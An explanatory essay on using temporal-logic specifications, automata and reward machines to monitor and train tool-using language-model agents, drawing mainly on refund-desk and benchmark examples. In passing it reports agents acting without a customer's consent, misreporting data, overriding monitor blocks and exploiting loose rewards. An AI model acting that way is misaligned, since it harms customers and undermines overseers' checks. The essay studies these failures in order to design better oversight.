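# Can formal task specifications cover open-ended work by language-model agents?

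## What is a formal task specification, and what makes an agent's task open-ended?

A formal task specification states what must be true during a piece of work, or at the end of it, in a language whose syntax and meaning are exact enough for a program to check. Chip designers and the builders of reactor control systems use such specifications because their mistakes are expensive. Researchers now also write them for language-model agents, which are systems in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. The specifications appeal partly because a checking program gives the same result every time it checks the same run, while a human reviewer or a second model may not. But people give agents much work that nobody has fully described, and it is unclear how much of that work a formal language can cover.

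### Tool calls and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding two parts, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the runtime and the tool runner in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The runtime searches the model's output for a tool call, which is the name of an available function and its arguments. The tool runner executes the call, which may read a database or move money, and returns a result. The runtime appends that result to the model's input, the model produces its next output, and the process repeats.

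The trace is the recorded sequence of calls, with their arguments and results. For an agent that handles refunds at an online shop, a short trace might contain three calls. The agent calls `find_user` with an email address and gets back a customer number. It calls `get_order` with an order number and gets back the order, a $40 lamp that this customer paid for by card. It then calls `issue_refund` for $40 to the same card and gets back a success message. The model may produce pages of reasoning between calls, but that reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls, so they are a natural place to put a check.

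The shop has three requirements for its agent:

- Verify the customer's identity before refunding anything.
- Escalate to a human colleague if the customer is distressed.
- Settle the complaint fairly.

A manager could list all three in one staff memo without any employee finding it odd, but they are very different things for a program.

### From a sentence to a machine

A specification starts from atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as "identity was verified" or "the agent issued a refund". Its vocabulary is the full set of propositions, predicates and object types it may mention. A labelling function determines which propositions are true at a given moment of a run. It takes the history so far and returns a subset of P, the set of propositions. For example, after a successful `find_user` call it returns {verified}. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*,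 point out that the symbols mean nothing without a labelling function, and compare the situation to a boss who tells you to fetch the "dax" and throw away the "blick".

Temporal logic combines propositions across time. The version for finite traces, LTLf, adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X (next), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The identity requirement becomes

(¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund

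which reads: no refund happens until the agent has verified the customer, or no refund ever happens. A follow-up duty looks like G(refund → F confirm), meaning that a confirmation message must follow every refund. Finiteness matters for this second formula. In a run without end the agent could always send the message later, so no moment would ever prove it guilty. In a finite trace the end of the session settles the question. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treat such a duty as pending while the session runs and as failed if the session closes without the message.

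A standard construction turns any LTLf formula into a finite-state automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton for the identity rule needs three states, called "waiting", "cleared" and "broken". It starts in "waiting" and moves to "cleared" after a successful verification, or to "broken" if a refund happens before then. Once it reaches either state, it stays there. The automaton rejects the trace if it finishes in "broken". The checker only has to remember the current state, so it never has to reread the conversation.

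A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that gives rewards on its transitions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with a reward of 0. In the paper's simple version, one function maps the current state and the set of true propositions to the next state, and another maps the same pair to a numerical reward. The reward can therefore depend on earlier events, so the robot gets 1 for reaching the office with coffee and 0 for reaching the same square without it. A reward machine for the refund agent could give 1 for a refund made in the "cleared" state and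 end the episode with 0 for a refund made in "waiting".

One specification can therefore serve several purposes. An auditor can run it over a finished trace to get a verdict. A monitor can run it live by adding each proposed call to the trace, advancing the automaton, and refusing the call if the result is "broken". In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent proposes a $127 refund for an order whose return has not yet shipped, and the monitor blocks the call because the agent has not confirmed receipt of the goods. The verdict can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use a single specification for all three purposes in *AgentLTL*. Unlike the other uses, blocking cannot catch a confirmation message that the agent never sends, because no single call breaks the rule requiring it. The most a monitor can do is remind the agent before the session closes, as Xiao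 and colleagues' system does.

### Where the facts come from

The identity rule can be checked from the logged tool calls alone, by seeing whether a successful lookup precedes the refund. Kamath and colleagues write a stricter version that also queries the shop's database to confirm that the verified customer owns the order. They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent under an LLM-based guardrail had opened a customer's order without verifying anyone. With their enforcement on, the share of behaviour that conformed to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks. Those models are now more than a year old and newer ones may break the policy less often, but the check does not depend on the model. The same approach works for the refund's destination. *LedgerAgent*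 (2026) describes a rule that compares the destination with the payment history on the order record, so no model has to judge from the conversation whether it is correct.

The distress rule has an equally short formula, G(distressed → F escalate), and its automaton is no more complicated. But no tool returns "distressed", so a person or a program has to read the customer's messages and decide. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) define labelling functions broadly enough that a trained classifier, a human rater or a language model can supply the labels. One of their examples is a rule that the agent must "warmly greet" the customer. They compared two ways of auditing agents' logs in three simulated environments. In one, a language model read the log and the rules and judged compliance directly. In the other, a language model only labelled individual events,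 and a temporal-logic monitor checked the labels against the rules. The second method did better, and small labelling models with a monitor matched or beat much larger models that judged compliance directly. One reason is that models often fail to connect events that are far apart. In synthetic traces, the smaller models began to fail once about ten steps separated the two events that a simple rule connected.

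I don't think that result shows that distress is easy to label, because the propositions in those environments were facts about trucks, recipes and thermometers, which have correct answers in the simulator.

Their guarantee that a reported violation is real also holds only if the labelling function is perfect. If the labeller misses the customer's distress, the automaton receives no signal of it and reports no violation.

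Labelling has long been a weak point. Li and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier work on training agents from formal languages built the labelling function by hand from the simulator's internal state, but a refund desk has no simulator. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the condition that labels must keep enough of the history to determine the reward and when the task ends. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only deterministic tests, but on a benchmark of 571 agent records, the unsafe records that their checker missed involved meaning rather than procedure. Such a test could search for the word "furious", but it would miss a customer who politely writes that the missing money was for the rent.

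The shop can still make progress on measuring distress by asking several people to label a few hundred conversations, checking how far they agree, and testing a classifier against their labels. That approach doesn't work for fairness. Suppose a birthday present arrived three weeks late and the policy covers only the $6 shipping fee. Two experienced supervisors who have read the whole transcript may disagree about whether $6 is fair, even though neither has misread anything. A language model will answer "fair" or "unfair" if asked, but the shop has no agreed answers for telling a good labeller from a bad one. It could instead require something measurable, such as a refund close to the median for similar complaints, but that is a different requirement, and an agent could meet it while treating a particular customer badly.

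### What "open-ended" means

A task is open-ended when nobody has listed all its relevant objects, acceptable methods or conditions of success before it starts. Variety alone does not make a task open-ended. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) generates large numbers of tasks such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", each with its own reward machine, but every fact that could matter to any of them is named before the first one begins. Their world contains four kinds of object in six colours, and its doors can be open, closed or locked.

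The refund desk task is partly open-ended. Orders and payment cards are recorded in a database, but a customer may present a product recall notice or ask about a dead parent's account. The agent can conduct the conversation in many acceptable ways, and the word "fairly" leaves part of the success condition undefined. A request to find out why customers are leaving and recommend a response would be far more open-ended in all three respects.

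Some of these kinds of openness interfere with formal checking more than others. A proof checker will accept a proof that takes a route nobody foresaw, because the condition for success was exact from the start. Open methods mostly interfere with checks done before a run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that such checks need a finite workflow laid out in advance, whereas most deployed agents plan as they go. A live monitor can check an improvised plan, but only the steps taken so far.

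### Five ways to fall short

A specification may fail to capture a requirement because of the language, the vocabulary, the people who set the requirement, the way they wrote it down, or the passage of time. It helps to distinguish these causes because they need very different fixes.

Sometimes the specification language cannot express the requirement. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so they cannot count without limit. For example, they cannot express a rule that the agent must send exactly as many confirmations as it has issued refunds, with no cap on either. A finite list of propositions also cannot include one for every order number that might appear as a tool argument. This is the most tractable of the five failures, because engineers can usually work around it. Xiao and colleagues keep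 counters outside the automaton, and *MENTOR* (2026) describes propositions with blanks, which the monitor fills in with particular bookings or customers during the run.

An expressive specification language may still lack a proposition that the task needs. If the shop's vocabulary has no proposition for "this product is under a safety recall", no formula over that vocabulary can set different rules for recalled products. Alamdari and colleagues list the difficulty of finding all the relevant propositions as one limitation of their method. (The frame problem, an old puzzle about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, is closely related.) Noticing that a proposition is missing is harder than adding it, which is often easy.

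Then there are requirements that nobody can state. The supervisors who disagree about the late present may each recognise a fair settlement on sight but be unable to write a rule that gives the same verdicts. Adding a new proposition named "fair" would not help, because they could not say when it applies.

People also misstate requirements that they understand. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Kamath and colleagues print two short formulas as illustrations. Specialists wrote them for simple policies, but the first seems unsound and the second incomplete. The retail policy lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and postcode, but the first formula mentions only the email lookup, so it would reject an agent that correctly used the name and postcode. The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card,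 but the second formula accepts any payment label containing "gift_card", whether or not the customer owns such a card. Other rules, or the refund tool itself, may well close both gaps.

Finally, a correct specification can go out of date, sometimes within a single conversation. In an example from *LedgerAgent*, a customer asks for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard, learns that the policy forbids it, and reluctantly accepts a refund to the gift card on file. Under a specification based only on the customer's first message, that outcome would count as a failure. The mechanical part of updating a specification can be easy. For example, the monitor of Alamdari and colleagues lets an operator add or drop a rule without rebuilding anything, provided that the existing vocabulary covers the rule.

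### The case for trying

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues argued in the position paper *Specifications* (2024) that a lack of specifications keeps the building of LLM systems from becoming an engineering discipline. Their reasoning starts from cars and conventional software. Engineers can verify a part only against a description of what it should do, and they can trace a fault only by finding the part that departs from its description. They can combine or reuse parts only if they know how each behaves, and they can let a system run without a human in the loop only if a program can tell a right output from a wrong one.

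The paper separates a statement specification, which defines what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can substitute the answer back into the equation. "Which is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but it gives the asker no way to check the reply. Several of the paper's examples of failures look preventable with better specifications. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, which a minimum-price rule would have caught.

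Stoica and colleagues concede that fully formal frameworks have covered only a narrow set of uses, mostly where failure has severe consequences, and that some prompts are inherently ambiguous. Someone who asks for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style may not know what a good one looks like before seeing it. Stoica and colleagues are still optimistic because they believe a clarifying question can resolve most ambiguity. For example, it can establish that a person asking how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris means the towns in California and Texas. They may be right about short questions, which supply most of the paper's examples. The claim is less convincing for long assignments, where many of the choices that need clarifying emerge only once the work is under way. The paper offers no measurements that support or contradict the claim.

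It predates the agent monitors described above, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, so it is a starting point rather than a final assessment. Those monitors have made checking a trace fast and repeatable, but progress on writing down what to check has been slower, and Dantas and colleagues still name specification as the bottleneck.

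## How is a tool workflow turned into an automaton and used to train an agent?

The identity rule and the duty to confirm every refund together make a small workflow, which fits into one formula:

((¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund) ∧ G(refund → F confirm)

*MENTOR* writes prerequisites like the one on the left more briefly, as ¬refund W verified. The W means "weak until", which can hold even if verification never happens, so the formula also covers sessions without a refund.

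### Building the refund automaton

If each step of the trace is one tool call, at most one of the three propositions is true at a time, and the automaton needs four states. The table gives the next state for each kind of call.

| Current state | Situation | verified | refund | confirm | Accepts if the session ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | No verification and no refund yet | cleared | broken | waiting | Yes |
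| cleared | Customer verified, no message due | cleared | owing | cleared | Yes |
| owing | A refund still needs its message | owing | owing | cleared | No |
| broken | A refund came before verification | broken | broken | broken | No |

A call such as `get_order` makes none of the propositions true and leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose an agent calls `find_user`, `get_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_confirmation`, in that order. The automaton starts in "waiting", moves to "cleared" at `find_user`, stays there at `get_order`, moves to "owing" at `issue_refund` and returns to "cleared" at `send_confirmation`. It accepts the trace. If the agent makes the same four calls but calls `find_user` only after `issue_refund`, the automaton enters "broken" at `issue_refund` and stays there whatever calls follow.

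Two refunds followed by a single confirmation would also pass, because one later confirmation satisfies "F confirm" for both. A manager who wrote "every refund" probably wanted a confirmation for each. The automaton matches the formula exactly, so the mistake is in the formula. One remedy is to use *MENTOR*'s propositions with blanks, which give each order number its own copy of the rule. In *MENTOR*'s travel example, a distance check on Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

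### What a monitor can decide before the end

A finished session either satisfies a rule or breaks it, but a monitor has to judge sessions that are still in progress. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for monitoring business processes that gives one of four verdicts on a rule after each event. A rule is temporarily true if the trace so far satisfies it but some continuation would break it. It is temporarily false if the trace so far fails it but some continuation would repair it. If no continuation can change the verdict, the rule is permanently true or permanently false.

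A program can determine these verdicts from the automaton by checking whether each state accepts and whether it can still reach a state of the opposite kind. In the refund automaton, "waiting" and "cleared" are temporarily true, "owing" is temporarily false and "broken" is permanently false. No state is permanently true, because another refund could always create a new duty. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that one automaton with its states marked this way gives the same verdicts as four separate automata.

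A monitor can refute the identity rule mid-run because "broken" is permanent. It can refute the confirmation rule only at the end, because one message can still move the run from "owing" to "cleared" until the session ends. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes a coarser scheme with only three verdicts: true, false and undetermined. Under that scheme, "cleared" and "owing" would both count as undetermined, so the monitor could not distinguish an agent that still has a message to send from one with nothing left to do.

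A monitor can make its final judgment before the session ends if ending the session is itself an action. *MENTOR* gives the agent a `done` call and blocks that call while a duty is unmet. Kamath and colleagues run a similar check when the model stops calling tools, and their system records the session as ended in error if required calls are still pending. De Giacomo and colleagues also formalize rules that take effect once another rule can no longer be satisfied. The shop could use such a rule to require a fraud alert after any unverified refund.

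### From a verdict to a score

Li and colleagues note that reward machines can express everything that LTLf can, so the refund automaton could serve directly as a training signal. If the designer awarded one point for each move from "owing" back to "cleared", an agent could earn a second point by refunding the same lamp again. The designer could close this loophole by giving the point only once, when a session that includes the refund ends in an accepting state, but this gives the learner very little information. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-scoring attempts more likely, and if every attempt fails, an all-or-nothing reward doesn't favor any of them. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes this problem for tool-using agents, where a wrong tool, a wrong parameter and a regulatory violation would all score zero.

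AgentLTL, the framework of Elkoussy and Perez, replaces the single verdict with a graded score. Its approach comes from DECLARE, a constraint language for business processes. A program evaluates each constraint directly on the recorded trace, without building an automaton. The basic predicates check whether a tool call occurred, how often, in what order, with which arguments and with what result. Users can add their own predicates as short functions. The predicate `Before(find_user, issue_refund)` compares the first occurrence of each call and is false if either is missing. A session in which the agent rightly refunded nothing would therefore fail this predicate, though it would pass the identity rule.

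Quantifiers let a constraint cover values that nobody knew in advance. A small program extracts a list from the trace, such as the order numbers that the agent refunded, and the checker substitutes each one into the formula. The rule that every refund needs its own message becomes

∀x ∈ refunded orders: CalledWith(send_confirmation, {order: x})

This catches the session with two refunds and one message. It would still accept a confirmation sent before the refund, because `CalledWith` is true if the call occurs anywhere in the trace. The designer would need to add an ordering constraint. A "for all" rule also holds automatically when its list is empty. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this with a constraint that everything named in an answer about a code repository must appear in a file the agent had read. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from what it had read, the share of its runs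 that met the constraint rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the additional runs were refusals, which met the constraint because they named nothing.

The constraints fall into six layers, each with its own weight. The right-hand columns of the table apply them to an invented example. The reference trace is the four-call refund above. The agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, which it should not use here. It makes the first three calls correctly but omits the confirmation.

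| Layer | What it checks | Weight of each constraint | Constraints in the example | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The right branch, and not the forbidden one | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | Arguments taken from the request | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| L3 | The whole sequence in order | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| L4 | The order of particular pairs of calls | 3.0 | 3 | 1 |
| L5 | The number of calls to each tool | 3.0 | 4 | 1 |
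| L6 | Complete arguments, including computed values | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |

The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

The 15 constraints weigh 34 in total and the four violated ones weigh 11, so C = 1 − 11/34 ≈ 0.68. Complete arguments have the lowest weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make every later argument wrong.

For training, Elkoussy and Perez combine this score with two other terms:

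R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d)

A is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. The distance d is a weighted count of the edits that separate the agent's trace from the reference trace. Each missing call, extra call or wrong tool adds 1, and each right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. In the example d is 1, so the last term is 0.25 × 0.37, or about 0.09. If the agent correctly reports a $40 refund, its reward is 0.34 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.68.

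Now suppose the agent sends the confirmation but skips the identity check. Its compliance score is 0.63 and its reward is 0.66. The shop would surely consider paying an unverified stranger much worse than forgetting a message, but the two rewards differ by only 0.02. The logic doesn't determine the weights, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the score. *ToolRLA* handles this by subtracting 10 for a compliance violation, more than the agent could earn from everything else combined.

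### Training a small model on the score

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 300 short tasks. Each prompt describes a procedure in words, such as calling a tool on a number and then choosing between two other tools based on the result. The tools do integer arithmetic and have uninformative names. For example, `tool_c` multiplies its input by 3 and adds 1, and `tool_d` adds up a list. The tasks follow 15 patterns of three to seven calls, some with an extra call at the start or end so that the model could not just memorize sequences. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model made 16 attempts per prompt, or 4,800 in all.

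On 39 tasks from two patterns absent from the training set, accuracy rose from 7.7% (3 correct answers) to 46.2% (18). It rose by the same amount, from 23.1% to 61.5%, on familiar patterns whose tools had new names. On the full benchmark of 360 tasks, many of them much longer than those in training, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and mean compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model kept cycling through its tools without making progress.

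The two "unseen" patterns were a loop and a series of branches, but the training set included other loops and branches. A harder test was a graph search using two tools that never appeared in training, where accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. That is good evidence that the model learned something more general than the 15 patterns, although it comes from one of the benchmark's twelve patterns and a single small model.

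Training failed on deeply nested procedures. Accuracy was still 0% on nested loops with branching, where the model could not produce a partly correct trace for the reward to reinforce. On a simpler nested loop from the training set, accuracy fell from six correct answers out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the untrained model had passed with very short traces that skipped the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's compliance score of 0.96 on those tasks, because the layer that counts calls should have penalized the missing ones. With only seven tasks, the drop may also be partly due to chance.

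It is also unclear how much the temporal constraints contributed, because the reported run used only one mixture of the three reward terms. The constraints and the edit distance carry much of the same information, since both came from the same reference traces. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains models for multi-step tool use without temporal logic. Its reward measures how many steps of a reference workflow the model covers in an order that respects their dependencies. Coverage alone would encourage extra calls, since each one is another chance to match a step, so the reward also penalizes excess calls. Removing that penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about 9 points. A fair test of AgentLTL would train the same model with and without the constraints, with everything else equal.

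### The same constraints as live checks

Elkoussy and Perez also used their constraints to intercept tool calls before execution, with seven larger models that they had not trained on the score. Interception can enforce only constraints that have a "bad prefix", an opening stretch of a trace that no continuation can repair. In their main setting, the checker blocks a violating call and sends the model a warning. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, the checker treats this as a deliberate override and lets the call through. Models overrode about 4% of warnings about arguments and about 1% or less of the other warnings.

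| Model | Compliance, unchecked | Compliance, checked | Correct answers, unchecked | Correct answers, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
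| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Compliance improved for five of the seven models, but accuracy fell for five. Average accuracy still rose by about two points, entirely because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Elkoussy and Perez write that the checks help most models on both measures, but their figures contradict this. A stricter setting, which ends the run after three violations of the same constraint, did more harm. It cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 55.6% to 32.5% because the model had no chance to recover.

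The losses probably occurred because the constraints prescribe one particular route. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was very accurate when unchecked, even though it passed only 15.3% of the full-sequence checks, so the blocks often interrupted a working approach. The live check may also have been stricter than the written constraint. As written, the full-sequence constraint has no bad prefix, because an agent that goes wrong can always start again and run the whole sequence in order. Yet the checker intervened 62,811 times to enforce it, more than for any other layer.

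Kamath and colleagues had better results enforcing only a few rules about identity and payment and leaving everything else to the agent. The open model Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of the retail tasks in τ-bench with the rules enforced and 25.5% without. Their measure counts only tasks completed within policy, which somewhat favours enforcement, and the two benchmarks are very different. Even so, forbidding a few dangerous actions seems safer than enforcing an entire script.

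### Where the constraints came from

For each task in AgentLTL's benchmark, a Python function carried out the procedure, recorded its calls as a reference trace and computed the answer. Software then derived the constraints from that trace, so nobody had to write them. Having a complete solution before the agent starts is sensible for an experiment, but a shop that already had a program to handle every complaint would not need the agent. Elkoussy and Perez say that experts would have to write the constraints in a real deployment. They also say they did not study how errors in those constraints would affect the scores and the training.

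The arithmetic tools also remove other difficulties, because they always return the same result for the same input, never time out and never receive an ambiguous argument. The generator could even determine the correct branch in advance by computing what every tool would return, whereas a refund agent learns only during the conversation that a parcel is lost or that the customer has moved. The specification also stayed fixed during the run, so it could not drop a step because an earlier call had returned nothing. A designer can write a conditional rule for that case, but only if they anticipate it. The training result is therefore good evidence about procedures that somebody has already worked out completely, but little evidence about open-ended tasks.

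### Rewards written by hand

In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tools and wrote their rewards by hand. They built synthetic copies of parts of Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's ticket tracker and wiki, and trained small Qwen models with GRPO on five kinds of task. A typical request is to create a sub-task under an existing ticket and assign it to someone. The reward gives about 0.10 for each correct argument, adds bonuses for reading a resource before changing it and checking it afterwards, and subtracts points for missing, duplicate or invented calls. The total stays between 0 and 1.

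The average reward rose to between 0.95 and 1.00 on four of the five kinds of task. The largest improvement was in creating wiki pages, from 0.35 to 1.00. These figures come from the same 6 to 12 prompts per task used in training, so they show that training can raise the reward on those prompts but not that the improvement generalizes to new ones.

The fifth reward was faulty. It gave 0.25 for every tool call up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for excess calls, so one run received full marks for calling the same function nine times. The reward values for the most complex task, which combines a ticket and a wiki page, have a less obvious weakness. Correct arguments add 0.90 and finishing both items adds 0.15, so an agent that reads nothing before writing can reach 1.05, which is capped to a perfect score. The trained model did read before writing, but the reward did not require it. An automaton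 for "no change before a read" would have rejected any trace that wrote first.

Vissa and colleagues tuned each reward through trial runs, and they conclude that tuning by hand does not scale to Atlassian's hundreds of functions. They expect that software could derive much of each reward from the functions' published descriptions, which list required fields and their types. The bonuses for doing things in the right order would still need manual work. This is discouraging for formal specification, because temporal logic is meant to capture the order of steps, and the existing documentation does not supply it.

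### Reward machines written by models

A language model might write the automaton instead. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and a picture of a task in a simulated world. The model produced a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function and a plain-language instruction for each state. A second model criticized the result over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct it. The agents that trained on these reward machines were conventional reinforcement-learning programs, much smaller than a language model and built for a single family of environments.

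In one experiment, an agent in a world similar to Minecraft had to collect wood, then stone, then iron before it could mine a diamond. The environment rewarded only the diamond, and an agent trained on that reward alone made almost no progress. An agent trained with a machine that also rewarded the intermediate steps consistently completed the sequence. The plain-language instructions also helped agents reuse skills. An agent that had learned to pick up a blue key in one task could do so in a new task whose machine contained a similar instruction.

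The study also covered 1,000 grid-world tasks, for which open models of different sizes wrote the automata and labelling code. Larger models were graded correct much more often, but another language model did the grading, so the scores do not prove that the specifications match the tasks. Some models wrote better automata than labelling code, which suggests that a correct formula is not enough unless the labelling code is also correct.

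The labelling code worked because a simulator stores facts such as "the agent holds the key" as variables. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, criticize ARM-FM for relying on the environment's source code in this way, and use a vision-language model to label images instead. Since these labels can be wrong, their system keeps a probability for each state of the automaton and updates them all after every image. At the refund desk, a doubtful identity check might lead to a 90% probability of "cleared" and 10% of "waiting". The update depends on how often the labeller errs on each proposition, which Parac and Ardon estimate by comparing its output with correct labels on a sample of runs.

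AgentLTL is unusual in using temporal constraints to train a language model. Research on richer formal rewards has mostly used conventional agents. *Do It for HER* (2026), for example, replaces simple propositions with logical formulas about data, which could express a condition such as "the refund does not exceed the price". Training for language-model agents more often uses hand-built scores like those of Vissa and colleagues. *ToolRLA* adds a final stage for ambiguous compliance questions. Experts compare pairs of responses, and the model learns from their preferences, so no one has to write a rule.

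## Does following the specified procedure mean that the task was done well?

An agent can refund the right amount to the right card without checking who asked for it, and a check of the shop's final records would miss this. It can also follow the refund policy perfectly but send only $6 to someone whose birthday present arrived three weeks late, which a check of the trace would miss. In AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right answer while ignoring the prescribed sequence. That harmed nobody, but skipping an identity check is more serious.

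### Right outcomes and broken rules

τ-bench scores a customer-service session mainly by comparing the database at the end with the one that a correct session would have left. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked more closely at sessions that pass this test. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task. Under their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a session counts as a success only if it also meets six criteria:

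- The agent's actions comply with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are true.
- Its claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- The prices, dates and other data it reports match what the tools returned.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers every direct question or explains why it cannot.

One failure disqualifies the session.

| Model | Retail, database check only | Retail, all criteria | Airline, database check only | Airline, all criteria |
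|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The criteria disqualified between 27% and 78% of the nominal successes and moved Mistral from second place to last in retail. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

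GPT-5 also judged the sessions, including its own, so the researchers read all 131 disqualified airline sessions themselves. They agreed with the judge on 124. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

Many of these sessions did not have a good outcome. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but still transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The session passed because the agent had looked her up and left the database unchanged. In another, Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. The database check is an incomplete specification because the database does not record the misinformed colleague or the six-hour wait at the airport.

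The Kimi session also contains a clearer case of a right outcome reached by breaking a rule. The customer wanted a refund as a travel certificate, but the system rejected it. Kimi then sent the $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking for the customer's consent. The final state was correct because the benchmark expected the refund to go to the gift card.

The database check can also reject good work. A customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent refused and eventually offered a new booking, which the policy permits. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The agent passed only because it did not make the booking, since the benchmark would have treated any new booking as an error.

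Another problem is that the six criteria give every violation the same weight. Misstating a baggage allowance disqualifies a session, and so does making a forbidden cancellation. Xiao and colleagues found an extreme example when they checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it did not complete any task all four times without a violation. Nearly all its passing runs broke a rule that few customers would care about, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

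### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

If agents skip steps, a developer could show them only one step at a time. Schabert and Peters tested this in *One Step at a Time* (2026), using a benchmark of standard operating procedures (SOPs). Nandi, Datta and colleagues built the benchmark's first version, described in *SOP-Bench* (2025). They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write procedures for ten kinds of work, including registering patients and classifying dangerous goods. The model also generated the data and tools, and human experts checked the results. They then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant detail and redundant tools. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the 1,811 tasks on average.

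The experts also checked that the data followed each procedure's logic, so an agent that follows the procedure correctly should reach the right answer. This makes SOP-Bench well suited to testing whether agents follow procedures.

Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials in 13 domains of a later release, using four open models. They rewrote each procedure with exact tool names, decision thresholds and keywords such as MUST and MAY. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server gave the model one step at a time and released the next only after the model reported a result.

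A trial counted as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools the task was supposed to need, in any order. A correct answer from a non-adherent trial was called "ungrounded". The table covers 12 of the 13 domains because the measure did not work for the other one. Its last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Adherent trials, whole procedure | Adherent trials, step by step | Change in all correct answers | Change in correct answers from adherent trials |
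|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 (may be chance) | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 (may be chance) |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 (may be chance) |

Ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. The smallest model, Ministral, gained the most from receiving the procedure step by step, apparently because it had trouble reconstructing a long one from its prompt. About two-thirds of its 6.5-point gain came from replacing shortcut answers with ones backed by tool calls, so its overall accuracy rose much less. The three more capable models became less accurate overall. Step-by-step delivery also cost two to three times as much per trial.

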